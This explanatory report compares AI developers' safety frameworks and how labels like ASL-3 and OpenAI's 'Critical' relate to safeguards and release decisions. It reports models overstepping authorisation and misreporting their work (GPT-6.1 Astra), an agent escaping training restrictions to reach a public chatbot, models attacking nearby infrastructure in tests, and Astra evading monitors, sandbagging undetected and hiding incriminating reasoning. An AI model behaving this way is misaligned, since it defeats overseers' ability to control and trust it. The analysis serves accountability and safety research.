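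Anthropic also tested people, in a trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for any of the six other developers it compared. Such a trial comes closer to measuring uplift, but a person who writes a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

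In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory. They randomly gave half of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The others had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

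The AI group could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4-series models, all without safety classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers. The group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The trial included two of the models that developers had treated as over a threshold, although participants had GPT-5 for only about two weeks.

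The main measure was whether participants completed the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's.

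Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because successes were rarer than planned, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other results suggest that AI did help somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the main results, the researchers pooled data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They infer that AI is unlikely to make success more than 2.62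 times as likely.

Even a precise estimate might not settle the finding. The same pooled model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, which, taken at face value, would mean about 87 successes per 1,000 novices instead of 66. OpenAI's threshold requires "meaningful" help and Anthropic's requires AI to "significantly" assist, but neither definition sets a numerical minimum.

The trial also doesn't show the most that these models could do. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, with errors that novices weren't equipped to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since people may get better at using AI and newer tools make fewer mistakes. But they also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and split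 the work into separate tasks, which made the work easier than a real project would be.

### Does precaution make the label uninformative?

The trial also illustrates the strongest argument for precautionary designations. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer that waited for this kind of evidence would have to either hold back every new model for months or release it with weaker protections in the meantime. Leaving out necessary filters is also a worse mistake than adding unnecessary ones, because it could contribute to an attack, while unnecessary filters inconvenience some biologists and can be removed later.

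The objection is that a label used this way measures the developer's uncertainty. Suppose Heron would barely help a novice, while another model would guide one through every step. If the developer can't rule out the Level 3 capability in either model, both are labelled "Level 3". The label may even reward poor testing, because a developer that tests less will have more it can't rule out. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating its recent models as High in biology as a matter of course, so the label no longer distinguished them.

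Precautionary designations also have no obvious end. OpenAI's framework doesn't list "treated as High" among the outcomes of a Safety Advisory Group review or specify what evidence would turn the precaution into a finding or remove it.

This is a good reason not to read a precautionary label as a measurement, but a weak reason to delay the protections. Developers can publish the missing information separately from the label. In the introduction to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported little more than a lack of definitive evidence. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it published the skills it was looking for, the scores, the scenarios the model failed and a conflicting outside result. Both models were "treated as High", but only the GPT-5.3-Codex account gives readers much basis for disagreeing.

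## Checking which protections are in force

The phrase "this model has ASL-3 protections" can mean that Anthropic's policy requires certain safeguards, that its engineers have switched them on, or that testers have shown they stop attackers. A policy can require a filter that nobody has built yet, and once the filter is running, it may be months before anyone knows how much it misses. Companies have published far more about which safeguards they require than about how well those safeguards work.

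### What ASL-3 requires

The ASL-3 Standard that Anthropic activated for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 comes from version 2.2 of its policy. The deployment half of the standard required Anthropic to show that its safeguards would hold up against persistent attempts to misuse "the capability in question", which for Opus 4 was help with CBRN weapons, so readers can't infer from the label how well Anthropic guards against fraud or hacking.

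The deployment standard has seven criteria. Anthropic had to work out how an attacker might cause a catastrophe, build several layers of defence, have testers attack them, fix any breach quickly, and decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk. It also had to set rules for trusted users, who may get a version with fewer safeguards if other controls give equal assurance, and explain how a model would meet the standard on a partner's computers.

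The criterion on attack testing requires that attackers be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm. A model can therefore meet ASL-3 and still occasionally give a dangerous answer, and someone who gets one useful answer before the filters catch up hasn't shown that the system fails the standard. Anthropic wrote in a short document on its ASL-3 safeguards that it worries most about universal jailbreaks, which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. That is a reasonable priority, since a novice building a weapon would need help with many steps.

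Anthropic set no pass mark for these tests, because the right one depends partly on how fast the company can spot and patch a jailbreak. It warned that a model might be unable to pass if the company released the weights or let untrusted users retrain it without moderation.

The security half covers theft of the weights, and here Anthropic lists the attackers.

| | ASL-3 covers | ASL-3 leaves out |
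|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Persistent attempts to get catastrophic help from a system open to general use | Misuse of other capabilities; isolated leaks that don't add up to consistent help |
| Theft | Hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees without access to the systems that process the weights, and state programmes that attack widely without singling anyone out | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically; about ten non-state groups with state-level resources; employees who have or can request access to those systems; insiders working for a state |

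Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. In its announcement, Anthropic called the standard suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", which is slightly too broad because the standard doesn't cover the ten or so most capable of those groups.

Most of the security criteria describe kinds of work, such as access controls, monitoring and audits. Anthropic gives one figure: it expects that 5–10% of its employees would have to work on security or closely related work. This figure measures effort, so a company could reach it and still have its model weights stolen.

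### The insider exclusion

Version 2.2, which excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the security standard, took effect only eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3.

Anthropic classes insiders as "basic" or "sophisticated" risks by their access, regardless of skill. A gifted hacker in the sales department is a "basic" risk if she has no access to the systems that process model weights. ASL-3 doesn't require Anthropic to be able to stop a junior engineer who can request an hour on those systems, because his access makes him a "sophisticated" risk.

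Anthropic called this a "minor revision", and the policy's changelog gives a separate reason for each of two dangers. With weapons, Anthropic worries about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thinks a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause that. With automated AI research, it worries about a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't usually require theft.

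Critics doubted that the change was minor. The policy doesn't define which systems "process model weights" or give the number of employees who could get access, so an outsider can't tell whether the exclusion covers a dozen people or half the company. Critics also objected that Anthropic had lowered a requirement just before it had to meet it. Some took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, but a later argument was that the exclusion could cover many more people if the word includes those at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models.

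Anthropic also argues that few employees could steal a model. This is the weakest part of its case, because one employee who posts the weights online makes them permanently available to everyone, whereas Anthropic can patch a jailbreak. The chance of such a theft may well be small, but it depends on the controls around those employees as well as their number.

Anthropic may still have those controls. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included ending permanent high-level access to the weights, requiring more than one person to authorise access, and planting fake weights to catch thieves. Many of the planned security measures were already in place by then. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised further work on insider protections to prepare for higher security levels. Its defences against insiders may therefore be better than ASL-3 requires, but the label can't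 show whether they are.

Anthropic also changed the deployment half in October 2024 while keeping its name, replacing listed controls with required outcomes. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called the new measures "more meta" and suggested strong outside auditing as a more ambitious check than a decision by two company officers.

Anthropic kept the label when it rewrote its RSP in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the protections it refers to include classifiers, access controls and security controls. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a good place to start checking what that means for a current model. One of them includes appendices on Anthropic's ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels and on the security of its model weights, but Anthropic redacted the appendix between them.

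### What Anthropic switched on

For Opus 4, Anthropic installed real-time classifiers trained to block dangerous uses. Under its 2024 plan, the classifiers would check the user's request, then score the answer as the model wrote it, so they could cut the answer off partway through.

More powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks offline, after the conversation. In an example from the 2024 plan, a small, cheap model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. An offline classifier can't block an answer the user has already received, but it can alert Anthropic before the same user gets more.

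Anthropic also gives some users access to models without these classifiers restricting the output, so the statement "Opus 4 has ASL-3 classifiers" is true of the ordinary product but not for every user.

On the security side, TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Anthropic had restricted outbound network traffic. This works because the weights of a large model are an enormous file. If they take up one terabyte, a thief with a connection of one gigabit a second could copy them out in a little over two hours. At ten megabits a second, the same theft would take more than nine days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. (The figures are invented, and Anthropic's real limits may be quite different.)

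### OpenAI's list of possible safeguards

In Appendix C of its 2025 framework, OpenAI describes the safeguards it might use for a model at High. To argue that it has dealt with misuse, it can make one or more of these claims about each way a user might cause severe harm:

| Claim | Safeguards that might support it | How OpenAI might test them |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't get the dangerous help | Training the model to refuse; removing dangerous material from its training data | Expert attacks, public rewards for jailbreaks |
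| OpenAI will catch them before they do too much harm | Classifiers, human review, account bans | How often monitors miss an attack; how long a new jailbreak survives |
| The people with access won't misuse it | Identity checks, limits on use, gradual release | Watching for abuse as access widens |

OpenAI's table shows much more clearly than the ASL-3 criteria what a safeguard might look like, but it is less binding. OpenAI calls the examples illustrative, says that many of the techniques need more research, and warns against treating them as a definitive list for any launch. A reader therefore can't infer from "Meets the High standard" that any particular safeguard in the table is in force.

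The security section of the same appendix is firmer. OpenAI says it "will require" the listed practices for High models, including strictly limited access, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock, and regular outside audits. But it describes the attackers these controls must defeat only as "external and internal adversaries". An outsider could check whether OpenAI has the controls and still not know whether it expects them to stop a foreign intelligence service.

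OpenAI also lists safeguards against the model itself, such as human approval of its actions, logs that nobody can edit, and limits on its internet access. It requires such safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. Neither half of ASL-3 covers harm from the model itself, since both concern people who misuse or steal a model.

Appendix C has no standard for Critical. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, it said the safeguards had to stop malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish. They also had to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own. OpenAI concluded that Astra's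 safeguards were sufficient for release, but its post gives no figure that they had to reach.

### How measurable the standards are

This lack of figures is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI split the first round of scoring, and two more checked the results for consistency. A score of 0% means the framework never mentions the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard.

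The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would have scored 54%. On "risk treatment", which covers safeguards and their monitoring, the median was 21%.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 34% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 41% |
| Describes in words how well misuse safeguards must work | 50% | 75% | 75% |
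| Gives a number for how well they must work | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Offers proof that they will be good enough | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Has outsiders verify this | 10% | 25% | 25% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest, for example, a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time. No company had a similar numerical limit. Companies described their security measures in more detail than their misuse safeguards, perhaps because security teams can draw on decades of work in ordinary computer security.

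The scores rate companies' written policies, regardless of whether the companies follow them or how good their safeguards are. The researchers checked whether a policy contained a commitment but didn't judge its quality, so a precise but far too lenient target could still earn points. Reasonable people could disagree about many of the 780 individual scores, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means little. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

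A target such as "jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time" means little unless the company specifies who is attacking, for how long and with what tools. A company could also meet the target by testing against weak attacks. But if it published both the target and the method, outsiders could at least tell if it missed the target.

### Evidence that the safeguards work

In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic says the standard aims to make its models "harder to use for catastrophic harm" and their weights harder to steal. "Harder" is a comparison, so useful evidence would show how much more effort an attacker needs with the safeguards on, especially to find a universal jailbreak, and a list of installed classifiers doesn't show that.

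On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the refusals therefore fell by nearly four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. That looks like a real improvement, but these figures leave out a good deal.

The comparison seems to measure only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs classifiers around its models and looks for abuse afterwards, but it gave no success rates for those layers. It had concentrated on the surrounding system for GPT-5.6 and put more of its effort into the model itself for Astra, so the comparison may exaggerate how much safer the whole product became. A classifier may still stop an attacker who gets past Astra's refusals.

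Attackers can also reword a request and try again. If each rewording had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. With a 41% chance each time, they would almost certainly get one. Real attempts aren't independent. A user who keeps asking may also attract attention, which is one reason OpenAI has extended its monitoring of high-risk users across conversations. The refusal rate alone doesn't measure how often that monitoring works.

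OpenAI didn't publish the number of requests in the test, the strength of the jailbreaks, or how useful the answers were when the model failed to refuse. The figure also doesn't show how often Astra refuses legitimate work, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It promised more detail on its cyber safeguard testing in Astra's system card, which may include some of this missing information.

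OpenAI also tested what the models do without a malicious user. It gave them extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The safeguards weren't active, so the result is evidence about Astra's behaviour, not about whether the monitors would stop a model that misbehaved. OpenAI also didn't report the number of tests, and zero out of 20 would be much weaker evidence than zero out of 2,000.

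In the same post, OpenAI said that tests it ran afterwards showed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Those safeguards weren't protecting the evaluation in which the break-in happened. Even when a company truthfully says that it has a safeguard that works, a reader still has to ask where it is running.

### Two filters under one label

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, uses it in a chat app and in a research assistant. Both products have biology filters and carry the label "Level 3 protections". In a year, each product receives 1,000 attempts to get help with a weapon. The chat app's filters miss 5% of them, and the research assistant's miss 0.5%.

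The chat app lets through 50 attempts and the research assistant lets through 5. If each success is equally likely to lead to harm, the residual risk from misuse is ten times higher in the chat app, although the model and the label are the same. If the research assistant attracted 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000, it would also let through 50, because the extra attempts would cancel out the benefit of its better filters.

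The developer might not notice the difference without a lot of testing. If testers make 20 independent attempts on the chat app, its filters have a 36% chance of blocking all of them (0.95^20), and the developer might conclude that the filters are excellent. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.5%, testers would need about 600 attempts with no misses. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they had tried.

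## Telling a label from a decision to release

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Later that month it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had overstepped its instructions and misreported what it had done. Someone who knew only the labels could not have predicted either decision.

### Astra, step by step

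OpenAI's announcements about Astra came within four weeks, and several of them combined a finding, a standard and a decision in one post.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI announced | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Finding, unsettled |
| 7 August | It is pausing Astra work that falls short of new security requirements | Standard, and a decision about development |
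| 18 August | Its largest planned training run is on hold, while some Astra work continues | Decision about development |
| 1 September | It restarted the large run on 28 August | Decision about development |
| 1 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold | Finding |
| 1 September | Astra's safeguards are good enough for release | Judgement that the standard is met |
| 1 September | Only some users will get the most advanced cyber abilities | Deployment decision, planned |
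| 3 September | It is releasing Astra | Deployment decision, carried out |

OpenAI responded immediately to the unsettled finding by moving Astra work to isolated test environments with restricted network access and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It had not decided against a release. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was already working towards general availability because he didn't think keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was a good strategy.

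OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the post of 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The post cites both the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the pause came after the break-in and was meant to harden its training systems. Astra played no part in the break-in, so the pause shows little about what a Critical label itself requires.

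OpenAI resumed large-scale training of future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it told the public that Astra was Critical.

The two judgements of 1 September rest on different evidence. The finding concerns what Astra can do for a user with special access, and the judgement about safeguards concerns the refusals, filters and monitoring around it. If somebody found a jailbreak that worked on most cyber requests, the judgement about safeguards could fail, but the finding would still be right. OpenAI put safeguards around the ability that earned Astra its rating but didn't remove it, so anyone who got past them would be using a Critical model. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, describes the released model as Astra "minus the part that had earned it the rating", which is a fair summary of what most customers get but not of the model itself.

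On release day the company also disclosed a weakness in one of those barriers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its own written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI says that outside these tests Astra respects security limits better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop is encouraging unless the flags came partly from reading the model's reasoning, in which case some of it could be due to Astra revealing less there.

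However, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. The attacks were simulated, and a different test can easily give a different result. Still, within weeks of the release, outsiders had reason to question the word "sufficient".

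### Did OpenAI follow its halt clause?

OpenAI's April 2025 framework does not forbid releasing a Critical model whose safeguards are good enough. But in all three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework's clause calls for a halt, but OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under the new controls.

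OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that the clause applies to a model that has reached Critical, and on 7 August the company had only failed to rule this out. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have treated such a model as if it had crossed the threshold, but OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule. OpenAI does say that models "forecasted to reach" Critical need additional safeguards during development, and Astra got something close to this. The second defence is that the clause only requires OpenAI to specify a standard, not to publish or meet it before work resumes.

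The second defence is hard to check. OpenAI's August posts describe security controls in some detail, including stronger isolation and encryption of the weights. But OpenAI first said publicly what a Critical model's safeguards must prevent on 1 September, in the same post where it declared them good enough. The published record doesn't show whether OpenAI wrote that standard in early August and then tested Astra's safeguards against it, or settled it after seeing the results. The process worked roughly as intended if the standard came first, but otherwise the standard was much less of a constraint.

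OpenAI could have settled this in advance by updating the framework before any model reached Critical, which it had expected but not promised to do. It announced a rewrite on 18 August, but the words "Preparedness Framework" in the 1 September post still link to OpenAI's April 2025 announcement.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said in 2025 that even for High it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The objection is stronger for Critical, for which OpenAI had given no examples of suitable safeguards.

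A separate complaint concerns a different set of levels, the Tier 1 to 3 ratings in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out risk assessments it had committed to publish. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the group looked for the tier ratings, including one for loss of control, and found none for Astra or for two GPT-5.6 releases. OpenAI rejects the accusation and says it publishes its results in system cards and safety frameworks.

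OpenAI published evidence that bears on loss of control, such as the results on evading monitors. But the group argues that a tier determines which protections OpenAI has promised, so without one, readers can't compare the promise with the product. "Critical" is a finding about hacking, so it can't substitute for a loss-of-control tier.

### One model, several deployments

OpenAI gave Astra one cybersecurity label and several sets of conditions.

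| Who is using Astra | What is different |
|---|---|
| Most customers | The model refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations of an attack) |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | The model refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and monitors look across conversations |
| A small group of testers | They can use Astra for advanced security work; OpenAI planned to widen this through its Daybreak Blue programme |
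| OpenAI's own staff | Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and runs under stricter isolation |

The detail about proof-of-concept exploits comes from eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the rest from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that limiting access also delays businesses and agencies that want to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The same safeguard can work differently across products. When the monitor for misaligned actions stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action and continue, but if the customer is using Astra through the API, the task ends.

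The list of deployments also grew after launch. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Because these agents have more time to do something nobody asked for, the argument for their safeguards may need to be different, though the capability finding can stay the same.

Sometimes a developer changes the model as well as the conditions of access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to be more permissive about security work. At the time, OpenAI was expanding its trusted-access programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The stated purpose of the training was to change which requests the model would refuse, so the separate name does not necessarily mean that the model is much more capable.

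Anthropic also gives its Fable and Mythos models separate names. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of fears about its hacking ability. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and reserved Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had picked, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*.

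The names show who can get each model, but not why. If Fable and Mythos are the same model behind different filters, a capability finding about one covers both, as it does for Astra's customers and testers. If Mythos is the more capable model, each needs its own finding. Similarly, a finding about Mythos 5 doesn't automatically apply to Mythos 5.1. A reader comparing Fable and Mythos can check Anthropic's system cards to see whether the company reports one set of capability results or two, and which filters were on during the tests.

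In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic counts exempting trusted users from its filters among its "ASL-3 protections", so a filtered public model and an unfiltered partner model could both carry the ASL-3 label. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, but the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so that decision can't have followed from crossing one.

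### A release withheld over behaviour

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

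Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. An agent that stops at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that never stops will eventually do something its user didn't allow. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, she said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work.

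These findings concern what the model tends to do, while High and Critical concern what it is able to do. The press reports don't connect the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra to a capability threshold or give a level for the model. OpenAI's decision to withhold it and release GPT-6 Astra isn't evidence that the newer model was more dangerous in the sense the labels measure, although it may have been.

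Capability still affects how much such behaviour matters. Under OpenAI's framework, one way to argue that a very capable model is safe is to show that it reliably follows instructions, and GPT-6.1 Astra's test results would weaken that argument. Suppose two models exceed their instructions equally often, but one can break into hardened systems and the other can only write emails. A developer could reasonably release only the second. The label helps determine how well behaved a model has to be, but here too it doesn't settle the decision to release.

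Readers also can't tell from the word "shelved" what will happen to a model next. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI would keep the base model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. In November, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Much of the model could therefore reach customers later under another name.

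### When competitors change the decision

Both OpenAI and Anthropic let other companies' behaviour affect what they do with a dangerous model. That behaviour can change the protections the model needs or the developer's willingness to wait, but it doesn't change the model's capabilities.

OpenAI's clause lets it lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include announcing the change and staying more protective than the competitor. The clause applies even if the competitor has developed the system but not released it. Fortune (2025) reported that the idea drew criticism as soon as the framework came out.

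The reasoning depends on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Suppose a competitor's unprotected model helps 100 would-be attackers a year. With weaker filters, Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, would help 20, but 18 of them would otherwise have used the competitor's model. Heron's marginal contribution would be two attackers, although it would help 20. If the competitor then protected its model, the other 18 could get help only from Heron, and Heron's marginal contribution would rise to 20 without any change to Heron. Because OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the competitor, it would then have to raise its own requirements again.

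Competitors can also influence a release without the clause. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require a separate public announcement each time, so competitors may have affected a decision even if there was no announcement.

Anthropic changed its position more fundamentally. Until February 2026, it was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, unless a competitor went ahead without them. Version 3.0 replaced this with narrower commitments to delay, which version 3.4 sets out in an appendix. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong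 evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such an argument, it will delay until it at least matches their level of protection.

People worry most about the situation between these two, in which a competitor is close behind and careless. In the new appendix, Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in that situation. It also makes none when it can't tell which situation it is in, and it expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell. Under the 2025 policy, by contrast, uncertainty about a model led to stronger protections.

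Both commitments cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those past its threshold for automated research. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or an expert team make a new one, doesn't trigger either commitment. Anthropic still plans to protect such a model at least as well as its current ones, but it no longer promises to wait when a model crosses a weapons threshold.

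In April 2026, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but it did not say what would make it pause.

The appendix to Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy still contains promises to delay, though they would apply only in unusual conditions. The blogger thezvi therefore overstates his case when he argues, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent". He is more convincing when he says that Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first, whereas the old exception applied only if a competitor had passed one or was about to. He also credits the company with announcing the change before it had to break the old promise. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold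 the company accountable for breaking its word.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument about the effects of a pause, but it doesn't make Anthropic's model any safer. A decision to go ahead on these grounds is therefore not a finding of low risk.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing down, while Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called this a reversal of roles, but it is a weak test of the two policies because OpenAI had just had a serious incident in its own systems.

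### Risk before any release

A deployment decision controls who outside the company can use a model. The break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model under test, and according to ITPro, most of OpenAI's other incidents with runaway agents also came from its own testing.

OpenAI admitted on 18 August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It has since extended monitoring to all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what is used to run the monitored models.

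An incident on 20 September tested the new system. According to Mint, an agent other than GPT-6.1 Astra, which was in training and supposed to be offline, found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had said in August that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that class, the response was slow even though the monitor had worked.

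OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place. An incident, rather than a label, prompted this halt, which was broader than the one that followed the possible Critical finding in August.

By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. If Anthropic starts using a model internally between Risk Reports, and the model's risks are serious enough to bring it within the reports' scope, the next report must discuss how Anthropic made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, so outsiders may learn of the risks before the next report. But employees may already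 be using the model when Anthropic makes that determination.

Withholding a release doesn't necessarily end internal use. ITPro reported that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company.

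## Correcting mistaken claims and comparisons

### A capability reported as a risk

On 1 September 2026, Axios reported OpenAI's determination that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk", and called this "the first time any model has posed such a risk". OpenAI had written that Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", and on the same day it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, arguing that they would keep the risk low enough. Someone who read only the Axios sentence could wrongly conclude that OpenAI was about to sell a product it considered critically risky.

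Axios's mistake is partly understandable, because "Critical" was a risk level in OpenAI's 2023 framework, and the current framework still defines it as a capability that presents "a meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat. But that definition refers to the risk before accounting for safeguards. Axios also used the phrase "capability threshold" near the top of the article, so a careful reader could work out what OpenAI meant.

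"Any model" is too broad as well, since OpenAI was speaking only about its own models. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so a Claude model could be as good at hacking as Astra and never get an equivalent label. An accurate sentence is about as long as the original:

> OpenAI says Astra is its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework.

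### Two frameworks in one list

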